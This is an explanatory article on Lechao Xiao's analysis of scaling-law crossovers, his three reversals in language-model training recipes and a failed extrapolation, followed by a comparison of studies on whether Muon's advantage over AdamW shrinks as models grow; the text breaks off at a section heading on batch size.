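# Lechao Xiao on scaling-law crossovers and comparing models when only one large run is affordable

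## Xiao's question: how to compare methods when the large model is trained once

A scaling-law crossover occurs when one method for training a neural network gives the better model up to a certain size of training run, and another method gives the better model beyond it. This is a practical problem for developers of large language models, who compare methods on small models because small models are cheap to train, and then commit to one very large run. If the crossover falls between the two sizes, the developers will choose the wrong method for the large run. They may never find out, since nobody trains the large model again with the method they rejected.

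Lechao Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named the phenomenon in a September 2024 paper, revised in February 2025. According to Google Research's *Lechao Xiao*, an older staff profile, he earned a PhD in mathematics at the University of Illinois and taught at the University of Pennsylvania, where he worked on harmonic analysis (roughly, the study of functions as combinations of waves). He then joined Google to work on the theory of deep learning. In the 2024 paper, he describes three crossovers in his own training runs and asks how to compare models at a scale where only one training run is feasible.

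### The validation set and its limits

Researchers used to compare two methods by training a full-size model with each, testing both models on a validation set and keeping the method that produced fewer errors. The validation set was kept out of the training data, so the scores were a fair guide to performance on new data. Xiao regards this procedure as simple, reliable and cheap, with sound theory behind it.

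It also suited the sizes of the time. A researcher could try an idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images, and then move up to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. Even on ImageNet, researchers could afford to repeat the training many times to tune the hyperparameters, the settings that are chosen by the researcher rather than learned by the model. The best known is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's parameters. So the inventor of a new optimizer, the algorithm that computes those updates, didn't need to explain how its learning rate should change in a model a thousand times larger, because users could tune it themselves.

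They can't do this with large language models. Xiao's example is choosing between 1 and 2 for a minor setting in a model with 100 billion parameters. The setting, called gradient clipping, caps the size of the error signal behind each update. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text. With 2 trillion tokens, which is typical for a model of that size, one run takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Comparing the two caps directly takes two such runs, and there are dozens of other settings.

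Frontier runs are larger still. The largest known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is the training run for xAI's Grok 4 model, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Xiao measures compute, the total number of operations in a training run, in exaflops, which here means 10^18 operations in total, not per second. Grok 4 used about 500 million exaflops, around two million times the compute at which the last of Xiao's own crossovers appeared.

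*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026) points out that most such figures are indirect estimates that can be off by a factor of 30 or more. Not every leading model needs that much compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. But 10^26 operations is still 100 million exaflops.

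Labs train the large model only once, but they put a great deal of compute into experiments first, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the reason: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". Its account of Grok 4 may show what happens when a lab chooses wrongly. Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked the other labs' algorithmic improvements. So labs have plenty of evidence about methods, but nearly all of it comes from models smaller than the one they mean to build. They can still measure the finished model on a validation set, but they have no second finished model to compare it with.

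### From overfitting to compute

Xiao sees this change as part of a larger one. In what he calls the generalization-centric era, data was scarce relative to the size of the models. A network could come close to memorizing its training examples and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Much of the work therefore went into regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay, for example, steadily shrinks the parameters during training. In language-model pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict text, and there is far more text than it can absorb. Its error on new text therefore stays close to its error on the training text, and improving the model means lowering both together, with a larger model, more data or better use of the same compute.

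Advice from the first era may therefore fail in the second, and Xiao tested some of it. One old rule favors small batches, where a batch is the set of examples the model processes before each update. On ImageNet, with 100 passes through the data in every run, smaller batches gave worse results on the training images but better results on new ones, as the rule predicts. Xiao then trained language models of 19 million and 151 million parameters with batches of 16 to 1,024 sequences, tuning the learning rate for each batch size. Batches in the middle of that range gave the best results. Xiao limits the contrast to pretraining. In the later stages of training, data is scarce again and overfitting returns, and the same could happen in pretraining if compute keeps growing while the supply of good text does not.

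Researchers in this second era compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't measure what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards, so a lower loss shows only that a method is better at pretraining.

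### Where two scaling laws cross

When researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the same method, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such a curve. The form that Xiao uses can be written as

L(f) = a · f^(−b) + c

where f is compute and L is the loss. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The constant c is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never goes below. Each method has its own a, b and c, and a crossover is a value of f at which the curves of two methods intersect.

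As a made-up example, let c be zero and let f count compute in multiples of the smallest run. Method 1 has loss 1.00 · f^(−0.05) and method 2 has loss 1.05 · f^(−0.06). Method 2's loss is 5% higher at the smallest run but falls slightly faster as compute grows.

| Compute f | Loss, method 1 | Loss, method 2 | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.915 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 1 |
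| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 2 |

A team that stops at f = 100 has seen method 1 win all three comparisons. The only warning is that the gap shrinks from 5% to 2.6% and then to 0.3%. By f = 10,000 method 2 is ahead by about 4%, and method 1 would need about 2.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Researchers call that ratio a speedup. It is often more informative than the difference in loss, because loss falls so slowly that even a small difference takes a lot of training to close.

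The curves meet where f^0.01 = 1.05, so f = 1.05^100, or about 131. The hundredth power makes the crossing hard to forecast. Changing method 2's coefficient by 1%, from 1.05 to 1.06, increases the crossing 2.6-fold, to about 339. The crossing is also sensitive to the exponents. If method 2's exponent is 0.061 instead of 0.060, the curves cross at about 84, and if it is 0.059, they cross at about 226. In general the crossing lies at (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁)), so the closer the two exponents are, the more an error in the coefficients shifts it. Two methods worth comparing will often have similar exponents.

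The irreducible loss c also complicates the comparison. If both methods have the same c, the crossing stays where it was. Otherwise, the method with the lower c eventually reaches a lower loss regardless of a and b, and the two curves may cross twice. It is hard to estimate c from small runs because most of the variation in loss at that scale comes from the other term. Xiao's own forecast of a crossing from small runs placed it at more than ten times the actual scale.

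### Why Xiao expects crossovers

Xiao also has a general reason for thinking that crossovers are normal. Using "the same method at a larger scale" still leaves decisions to make, because someone with ten times the compute has to choose how to use it. Xiao considers six quantities: the width of the model, its depth (the number of layers), the amount of training data, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay. A scaling rule gives all six for any amount of compute. A standard model has about 12 × width² × depth parameters, and each parameter takes six operations per token, so for a given compute budget, choosing two of width, depth and data determines the third. That leaves five free choices at every scale. Trying three values of each would take 243 runs, and real training has many more settings than six.

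Every scaling rule produces its own scaling law. There may be an optimal rule that gives the lowest possible loss at every level of compute, so that no other law could cross below its own. But researchers can't search all possible rules at large scale. The rules in use come from habit, partial theory and fits to small runs, so they are unlikely to be optimal at every level of compute. Xiao concludes that any observed scaling law can probably be crossed by another.

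Xiao's best-known example concerns the amount of training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that data should grow as compute to the power 0.27, with most extra compute going into a larger model. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, put the exponent at 0.5, so that model and data grow at the same rate. If the two rules agree at some small scale and compute then grows a millionfold, Chinchilla's rule makes both the model and the data 1,000 times larger, while Kaplan's makes the model about 24,000 times larger and the data only about 42 times larger.

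Hoffmann's team recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers now call a model that follows this ratio Chinchilla-optimal. At this ratio, a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens, which takes 120 exaflops. Xiao also doubts that this recommendation is final, because the best exponent depends on the dataset, and developers often have to repeat the analysis when they change their data.

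Theory can supply part of a scaling rule. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for a network's starting values and learning rates, designed so that the best hyperparameters stay the same as the model gets wider. A developer can then tune a small proxy model and use its settings to train the large one. Xiao thinks this is useful but too narrow to settle the comparison of methods. The theory mainly covers width, while in real runs depth, batch size and the length of training also change. Developers also have to choose the optimizer, the architecture and the data, as well as the hyperparameters. And sometimes they need an amount rather than a ranking, such as how much extra training compute is worth using on a small model that will be cheaper to run.

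### Does a suboptimal rule have to be crossed?

The general argument has a gap. If a scaling rule is suboptimal, another rule does better at some scale, but their curves cross only if that other rule also does worse at a different scale. Suboptimality alone does not imply this. For example, if a rule's loss is 10% above the best possible at every level of compute, the optimal rule always does better and the curves never cross.

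Even the Kaplan example does not clearly show a crossing. If Chinchilla's rule is the best at every scale and the two rules agree at one point, then Kaplan's rule does worse on both sides of that point, with too little data above it and too much below. The curves would then touch without crossing. It is worrying that a respected rule could be wrong for two years without anyone noticing, but that is a different failure from a ranking that reverses.

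Read literally, Xiao's conclusion is too easy to defend. His definition counts any assignment of settings to compute budgets as a scaling rule, so one can always invent a rival with better settings at one scale and deliberately terrible ones at another, and the two curves will cross. Nobody would propose such a rule, and its existence doesn't help someone choose between two sensible methods.

Xiao points toward a better repair when he warns against overfitting to a finite scale. Researchers tune on small models. Suppose they have tuned a rule so well that nothing beats it at small scale. If the rule falls short at large scale, some rival beats it there, and that rival was either behind or tied at small scale. If it was behind, there is a crossover. If it was tied, the small experiments showed no difference between two methods that perform differently at large scale, which is no better for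 the person who has to choose.

Given that premise, the argument is good, but it depends on how well the methods are tuned. A carelessly tuned method can lose at every scale, in which case a small experiment gives the right answer. The argument also doesn't specify the scale at which a crossing should occur. A modest set of experiments could be enough to reach it, or it could be far beyond any run that anyone will pay for.

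## Three reversals in Xiao's training runs, and a forecast that failed

Xiao's training runs give some idea of how large a run has to be before a crossover appears. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (Xiao, 2024) compares three pairs of training recipes. In each pair, the recipe that matched or beat the other on small models did worse on larger ones. Xiao can explain two of these reversals but not the third.

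The models are decoder-only transformers, the kind of network behind GPT and most chatbots. Xiao used an open-source program called NanoDO to train them on 512-token sequences from C4, a public collection of web text. The optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models. A model's size depends largely on its width, D, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token.

### Learning rate

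For the first comparison, Xiao trained thirteen six-layer models with widths from 128 to 6,144. Each model trained for 200,000 steps with 256 sequences per batch. This used 26 billion tokens per model, far more than the Chinchilla-optimal amount for most of them. The learning rate was 2/1024, about 0.002, at every width.

The loss fell smoothly as the models got wider, until the model with D = 3,072, at roughly 100 exaflops, broke from the trend. Its loss had spiked between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and then recovered. Xiao tried QK-Norm, one of several known remedies for this kind of instability. A transformer computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and multiplies queries by keys to determine how much each token draws on the others. Training can become unstable if these products grow too large, so QK-Norm normalizes the queries and keys before they are multiplied. With QK-Norm,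 the spikes disappeared, the larger models improved, and the scaling curve was smooth again.

A team could easily have stopped once QK-Norm had removed the instability, but Xiao went on to compare the constant learning rate with a rate of 2/D, which falls as the model's width D grows. Up to D = 1,024 the two gave nearly identical losses, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. Beyond that width 2/D was better, with or without QK-Norm, and its advantage grew with size. Using 2/D also reduced the instability without QK-Norm. With QK-Norm alone, the learning rate was still too high for the wide models and wasted compute.

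Smooth training is weak evidence of a good learning rate. In separate experiments, Xiao found that the best rate was far below the highest rate at which training stayed stable. This held when he changed the optimizer, batch size or model size, and when he removed QK-Norm or weight decay.

This is the weakest of the three examples of a crossover. The two rules set the same learning rate at D = 1,024, so their curves have to meet there, at about 12 exaflops. If Xiao had fixed the constant rate at 2/512, they would have met at D = 512. Below the meeting point the rules perform about equally, even though at D = 128 one rate is eight times the other. The small runs therefore produced a near tie rather than clearly favoring the wrong rule, and a team would have had no reason to look for a better one.

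### Weight decay

Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, helps in pretraining even though there is hardly any overfitting to prevent. In a 151-million-parameter model, Xiao got a final loss of 2.952 with weight decay and 2.980 without it. His second comparison is about how strong the decay should be as models grow.

Xiao again used six-layer models, but this time he trained each one to the Chinchilla-optimal point, so wider models trained for longer. One recipe followed muP, the rules for reusing a narrow model's settings on a wide one. Xiao searched for the best settings at D = 512 and found a decay of 0.000566 per step, which he kept at every width, as muP's developers recommend. The other recipe used a learning rate of 2/D and a decay of 0.1 × 2/D, which is about 0.00039 at D = 512 and 0.00005 at D = 4,096. At the larger width, the muP recipe shrinks the parameters nearly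 twelve times as fast as the other recipe.

The muP recipe did better on small models and worse on large ones. Xiao thinks the likely reason is a mismatch between muP and the Chinchilla rule. The reasoning behind muP assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the model gets wider. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of data grows almost in proportion to the square of the width, so a constant decay acts on a wide model many more times. Xiao's measurements fit this explanation, since the parameters stayed much smaller throughout training with constant decay than with decay that fell with width.

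At a decay of 0.000566 per step, an update's contribution fades to about a third of its original size after roughly 1,800 steps (1/0.000566). To give a rough estimate of the effect's size, the table compares this fading time with the length of the run. The estimate assumes batches of 256 sequences, as in the first comparison, and ignores any change in the learning rate during training.

| | D = 512 | D = 4,096 |
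|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.7 billion | 27 billion |
| Training steps | 5,400 | 204,000 |
| Fading time with constant decay | 1,800 steps (33% of the run) | 1,800 steps (0.9% of the run) |
| Fading time with decay of 0.2/D | 2,600 steps (48% of the run) | 20,500 steps (10% of the run) |

The two recipes are fairly similar on the narrow model, but on the wide one, constant decay makes the final parameters depend mostly on the last 2% of the updates.

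Later work supports the idea that decay should depend on the length of the run, but suggests that 0.2/D isn't the best rule either. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) studied this fading time as a share of the run and found that the best share follows a power law in tokens per parameter. If every model gets 20 tokens per parameter, the best share should be the same at every width. Under the 0.2/D rule, the actual share falls from 48% to 10% as models grow, so by this standard the decay doesn't weaken fast enough.

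*Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) offers a competing explanation, in which muP equalizes the size of updates early in training, but training soon settles into a state where the effective learning rate depends on width. Its remedy is also a weight decay that changes with width. On this account, though, muP's settings could stop transferring even if every model trained for the same number of steps. Xiao's comparison can't separate the two explanations because his recipes differ in starting values and learning rates as well as decay.

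This reversal is more worrying than the first because the losing recipe was recommended practice and Xiao had tuned it by search. The search found the best decay for a model with D = 512, but that decay was bad for much wider models.

### Gradient normalization

In the third comparison, depth grows along with width, at six layers for every 512 units of width, and every model is again Chinchilla-optimal. The baseline uses a learning-rate formula that Xiao derived from a search. The rival recipe makes three changes to the baseline at once:

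- It replaces the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer, with a gated version in which one set of values controls how much of another set passes through. It also widens the hidden layer from 4D to 6D.
- It makes the weight decay four times as strong.
- It divides the gradient, the error signal behind each update, by its root mean square before passing it to AdamW.

The last change normalizes the gradient separately at each step, so a batch with an unusually large gradient counts no more than any other batch. AdamW alone doesn't ensure this, because it divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. That average cancels almost all the effect of multiplying every gradient by the same constant, but it doesn't even out differences between individual batches.

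At small scale, the new recipe lowered the loss. Gradient normalization in particular also made the model less sensitive to the learning rate, which is useful when tuning the large model's learning rate is impractical. Xiao remarks that it looked as though he might have found an innovation. But the advantage shrank as he trained larger models, and somewhere between 200 and 300 exaflops the baseline overtook the new recipe. A Chinchilla-optimal model trained with that much compute has about 1.5 billion parameters.

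Xiao doesn't know what caused the reversal. He asks whether gradient normalization becomes harmful at scale or just needs a different learning-rate formula. The second explanation is plausible because the formula came from the baseline, so the rival may have been running at the wrong learning rate as it grew. The stronger weight decay may also have contributed, given what happened in the second comparison. Because Xiao scaled up all three changes together, the curves can't show which caused the reversal, and one or two of them may still be improvements.

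Xiao points out that even if a repaired recipe were confirmed up to 1,000 exaflops, it might fail at 10,000. Frontier runs use far more compute than that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about four million times the compute at this crossing.

### The forecast

Xiao tried to predict where the two curves would cross in the third comparison by fitting a scaling law to each recipe. He took five models per recipe, none above 40 exaflops, fitted the usual power law with an irreducible loss, and extended the curves to 5,000 exaflops.

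The fitted curves crossed between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops, but the real crossing came 13 to 25 times earlier, at 200 to 300. The curves correctly predicted that the baseline would eventually win, so a team using them to plan a run of 10,000 exaflops would have chosen the right recipe if the baseline's lead lasted that long. But a team planning a run of 1,000 exaflops would have chosen the wrong recipe with false confidence.

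The forecast failed partly because a power law with an irreducible loss has three adjustable constants, and five points are too few to estimate them well. More small models would help with that, but might not have helped enough here, because the rival recipe stopped following its fitted curve at around 300 exaflops, close to where the real crossing occurred. The baseline followed its curve until about 1,000 exaflops. This suggests that one recipe started scaling worse than before, so the crossover was more than two steady power laws meeting. If so, even a perfect fit to the smaller models could have missed it.

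But long extrapolations can work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the same kind of formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched closely. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. Those forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

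OpenAI had more to work with than Xiao did. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the data behind OpenAI's loss curve, including GPT-4 itself, cover about ten orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI had also designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales, because it couldn't tune the large model directly. But it did not publish GPT-4's architecture, data, amount of compute or training method, so outsiders can't reproduce the forecast to learn what made it accurate. Xiao concludes that the conditions for such accurate forecasts remain unclear.

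OpenAI's task was also easier in that it predicted the loss of a single recipe, while Xiao needed to know which of two recipes would be better, which takes much more precision. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys published scaling laws and finds that nearly all the simple power laws, those without an irreducible loss, have an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute. A forecast with a 1% error would be good enough for most planning, but it couldn't reliably rank two methods whose losses differ by 1%, which is roughly the improvement from weight decay in Xiao's 151-million-parameter model. The GPT-4 result is good evidence that the loss of a well-behaved recipe can follow its scaling curve over a large increase in compute, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have predicted which of two such recipes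 would be better.

### How far the results generalize

Xiao's evidence comes from one codebase, one dataset and one optimizer, with short sequences and models that are small by current standards. He reports no repeats of the crossover runs, though in a separate study of batch size he reports five random seeds for one model (a seed fixes random choices such as the parameters' starting values). Chance is unlikely to explain the learning-rate result on large models, where the gap keeps growing from one size to the next. It could easily explain the constant rate's slight lead on small models, and it may have shifted the other two crossings somewhat.

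All three comparisons also measure only pretraining loss, so a winning recipe could still lose its advantage in later stages of training. If good text becomes scarce and overfitting returns, the stronger weight decay that did worse in the second comparison might become useful again.

These limits matter less for Xiao's main claim, that small-scale rankings can reverse, than they would for a practical recommendation. He needs only a few clear cases to support that claim, and the second and third are clear enough. The three cases don't show how often reversals happen, because he chose them to illustrate the phenomenon and doesn't say how many comparisons kept the same winner at every size.

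### What Xiao recommends

Xiao advises researchers to climb what he calls the scaling ladder, testing an idea at successively larger sizes until they either see a crossover or feel confident enough to bet on the idea at the size they want. He admits that this is expensive. Evaluating a single idea may take days or weeks, more than a hundred GPUs (the processors used for training) and a group of people, and each step up the ladder is more expensive than the last.

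He draws three lessons. The first is that results depend so heavily on how the hyperparameters change with scale that a good idea can fail because it was poorly tuned, and a mediocre one can succeed because the baseline was. His own third comparison may be a case of a good idea failing this way.

As a second lesson, Xiao argues that scaling up an existing idea and proving that it works at that scale deserves at least as much recognition as proposing a new one, because it takes a lot of effort and money, and faith in an idea that may still fail. Machine-learning researchers tend to reward new ideas, which are cheap to try on small models.

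The third lesson is that researchers who pursue only small-scale winners will miss methods that do well only at large scale. Xiao's example is the vision transformer, an image-recognition network that excels at large scale but may not stand out at small scale. This lesson is hard to reconcile with the ladder. Testing at successively larger sizes will catch a method that starts well and then falls behind, as the gradient-normalization recipe did, but a team with a limited budget will usually drop a method that does badly at the smallest size.

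## Does Muon's advantage over AdamW shrink as models grow?

Xiao's three cases don't establish how often a method that wins at small scale keeps its lead. Optimizers offer a broader test because several groups have compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, across a range of model sizes. When researchers tune both, Muon generally reaches a lower pretraining loss. The groups disagree about whether its lead shrinks as models grow. If it does, AdamW may overtake Muon before models reach frontier size.

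### One parameter at a time, or a whole matrix

Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, grids of numbers that convert one layer's values into the next layer's. AdamW ignores this grid structure and divides each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so a parameter with consistently large gradients takes steps of about the same size as one with small gradients.

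Muon works on the matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength, and in a typical gradient a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon averages the gradient matrix over recent steps and makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the weak directions also get a full-sized step. If the averaged gradient is M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, Muon's update is UVᵀ. Computing this split exactly at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications.

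Shampoo, an older optimizer, tracks the correlations between the gradient's rows and between its columns, and uses both to even out the update. SOAP tracks similar correlations, rotates the gradient so that they mostly disappear, applies Adam's parameter-by-parameter scaling, and rotates the result back. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo without its running averages reduces to Muon's update. SOAP and Shampoo need much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less memory than AdamW but more arithmetic at each step.

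### A lead that fell from 1.4× to 1.1×

Inventors of new optimizers often report speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2026, first released in September 2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues suspected that poorly tuned baselines had inflated these figures. Several of the inventors had used a GPT-3 training recipe as their baseline for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned only AdamW's learning rate in that recipe and got a speedup of up to 2 times, as much as many of the new optimizers were supposed to provide.

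They then compared eleven optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For each optimizer, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the search until no change helped. They ran the full search on the smaller models and retuned only the most sensitive hyperparameters on the larger ones. Using the same settings for every optimizer would have been unfair because their best values differ. Lion, for example, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW did best with 0.1.

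The matrix optimizers beat AdamW, but never by more than about 1.4×, and their advantage fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the models showed no visible difference in capability. With eight times the Chinchilla-optimal data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 66.98.

Wen and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 16 runs. Muon falls slightly behind AdamW when the curves are extrapolated to 7 billion parameters with Chinchilla-optimal data, which would be a crossover in Xiao's sense. But a run that size would take about 34 times the compute of the corresponding 1.2-billion-parameter run, and Xiao's failed forecast shows how far off such an extrapolation can be.

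Even at a fixed model size, the rankings changed with the amount of training data and the stage of training. Muon was the best optimizer at one to four times the Chinchilla-optimal data, but SOAP and another matrix optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. At sixteen times, SOAP beat Muon on models of both 130 million and 300 million parameters. During training, two optimizers' loss curves could cross several times as the learning rate fell towards the end. A team that compares half-finished runs to save compute may therefore pick the wrong optimizer even for the size it is testing.

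### A lead that stayed near 1.4×

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the same widths and depths and got a different answer. Their parameter counts, 190 million to 1.4 billion, are higher because they include the embedding and output layers. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model. For the larger models, they set the learning rate using muP, a set of rules for carrying settings from narrow models to wide ones, and made weight decay proportional to 1/width. They credit the decay rule to Xiao, who had seen it overtake constant decay with AdamW.

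With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speedup of around 1.4× at every size. When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed instead, the speedup quickly disappeared, and scaling only one of the two was not enough to preserve it. A rule that suits AdamW, making both settings proportional to 1/width, also worked poorly for Muon, whose speedup at 1.4 billion parameters was then below 1.1×.

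Under muP, AdamW's learning rate should fall as 1/width, while Muon's can stay the same for most matrices because Muon already fixes the strength of its updates. Many training programs multiply the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate, so a constant coefficient produces a decay that falls as 1/width with AdamW, without anyone planning it, but stays constant with Muon. This constant decay caused the problem in Xiao's experiment.

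Scaling weight decay as 1/width worked well for all the optimizers Qiu and colleagues tested it on. On the larger models, halving or doubling the decay gave no improvement beyond the 0.1% variation they saw between identical runs. These results don't show that the rule holds at every scale, because parameters and data grew almost in proportion to width in their main test of decay. The rule was therefore nearly the same as the alternative supported by Bergsma and colleagues, which ties decay to the length of the run.

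A rule like this may also matter less to a team that can tune at every size. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared scaled and constant weight decay in Muon. Scaled decay gave a 1.52× saving in compute when both used the same settings, but only 1.03× after Xin tuned each separately. Tuning also reversed the trend with model size. Over an eightfold range of sizes, the gap in loss shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte at shared settings, but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 when each was tuned.

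### Why a small error in loss matters so much

Qiu and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a short calculation. If loss follows a power law in compute, L ∝ C^(−α), then for small changes

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

At the usual exponent of about 0.05, 1/α is 20, so a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in compute. (The formula is an approximation. Lowering the loss by a full 2% would take about 50% more compute.)

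By the same calculation, a 1.4× speedup corresponds to a loss about 1.7% lower, and a 1.1× speedup to a loss about 0.5% lower. On the smallest model in Qiu and colleagues' study, the tuned losses were 3.236 for AdamW and 3.178 for Muon, a difference of 1.8%. The two studies therefore disagree about large models by only about 1.2% of the loss, and a badly chosen learning rate could easily cause a difference that small.

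### What remains unreconciled

| | Wen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per parameter, largest model | 20 to 160 | 20 |
| Batch size | 0.4 million tokens or more | 0.13 million tokens |
| Settings for the largest model | Extrapolated from tuning on models up to 520 million parameters | Carried over from the smallest model by muP and 1/width decay |
| Muon's speedup, largest model | About 1.1× | About 1.4× |

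Qiu and colleagues suspect that most of the conflict comes from how settings were chosen for the largest models. Wen and colleagues' methods give this some support. They treated the learning rate as the only Muon setting that needed retuning with scale, so they didn't adjust the decay coefficient separately. They ran a full search at 1.2 billion parameters to check their extrapolated settings, but only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were somewhat wrong at that size and AdamW's were right, Muon's lead would appear to shrink.

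But Wen and colleagues tuned carefully. They counted a setting as stable only if one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case they searched, a difference equivalent to about 4% of compute. An error of that size can't turn a 1.4× advantage into 1.1×, so for tuning to explain the difference, the error would have to grow considerably between 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Batch size doesn't explain it either, since Qiu and colleagues expect matrix optimizers to gain from larger batches, and Wen and colleagues used the larger ones. The datasets also differ, so a good way to test whether the Muon settings are responsible would be to run Qiu and colleagues' settings with Wen and colleagues' data and batch size.

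### Can transferred settings decide the comparison?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that reliable comparisons of optimizers depend on transferring hyperparameters well. Xiao had already argued that transfer wouldn't be enough, because it covers few of the choices developers make, deals mainly with width and doesn't measure trade-offs.

Qiu and colleagues' work weakens the objection about coverage. Transfer lets researchers compare optimizers without handicapping one of them, though it doesn't choose the optimizer. The muP rule for a new optimizer often takes only a few lines to derive, but someone still has to check it. Qiu and colleagues' rule for SOAP failed at realistic widths until they split the matrices into fixed-size blocks or normalized the updates.

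Qiu and colleagues' rules also worked on networks from 3 to 192 layers deep, and muP stayed close to optimal under Chinchilla scaling even though longer training violates its assumptions. But their main comparison covers only a threefold range of widths at a single batch size. The best learning rate fell slowly as the models grew, and they warn that their rule may break down at larger scales.

As for trade-offs, they quantify the speedups and also estimate that the best ratio of data to parameters is 9.6 tokens per parameter for Adam and 7.4 for Muon. These estimates are useful for planning a run, but they don't settle Xiao's example, which compares a small model trained on extra data, with an attention mechanism that needs less compute, to a Chinchilla-optimal model with the standard one. Good transfer looks necessary for a fair comparison at sizes where nobody can tune, but it doesn't remove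 the need to extrapolate from the sizes where the comparison took place.

### Giving every optimizer the same exponents

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) looked for a more reliable way to extrapolate. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, and first fitted a separate scaling law to each optimizer. These fits were unstable because very different combinations of coefficient and exponent matched the same runs almost equally well. AdamW's coefficient for model size was estimated at 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 when they left out one run at a time. The forecast that Muon will fall behind at 7 billion parameters also rests on separate fits, so this instability is a further reason to doubt it.

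Their alternative gives all the optimizers the same curve and lets each one rescale the model size N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A/(ρ_N · N)^α + B/(ρ_D · D)^β + E

Volkova and colleagues fitted A, B, E and the exponents to AdamW, with its factors ρ_N and ρ_D set to 1, and then fitted only those two factors for each other optimizer. On one family of models, Muon's factors were 0.96 and 2.08, as if it were training a model 4% smaller on about twice as much data. On another family they were 1.02 and 1.41. When they fitted the laws to models below a billion parameters and predicted the loss at 1.5 billion, the shared law had less than half the error of laws fitted separately to each optimizer.

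Two simple power laws with different exponents always cross somewhere. The shared law gives both optimizers the same exponents, so it excludes such crossings by assumption. If ρ_N is 1 and ρ_D is above 1, the rival optimizer beats AdamW at every scale, and AdamW always needs ρ_D times as much data to match it.

A crossing is possible only if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, as with Muon's 0.96 and 2.08. If model size is fixed, enough extra data shrinks the data term until Muon's disadvantage in model size outweighs its advantage in data, and AdamW does better. If data and model size grow together, the outcome depends on the exponents, which are 0.49 for size and 0.38 for data in the AdamW fit. Muon's disadvantage therefore shrinks faster than its advantage, and AdamW never catches up.

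The better predictions support the shared law, but they cover only a short step in model size. The law also fits the rival optimizers' existing runs several times less closely than separate laws do, so the exponents it assumes are equal may actually differ. Volkova and colleagues retuned only the learning rate at each size, carrying the other settings over from the 50-million-parameter model. They caution that the factors describe only the range they fitted.

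### Batch size can change the winner

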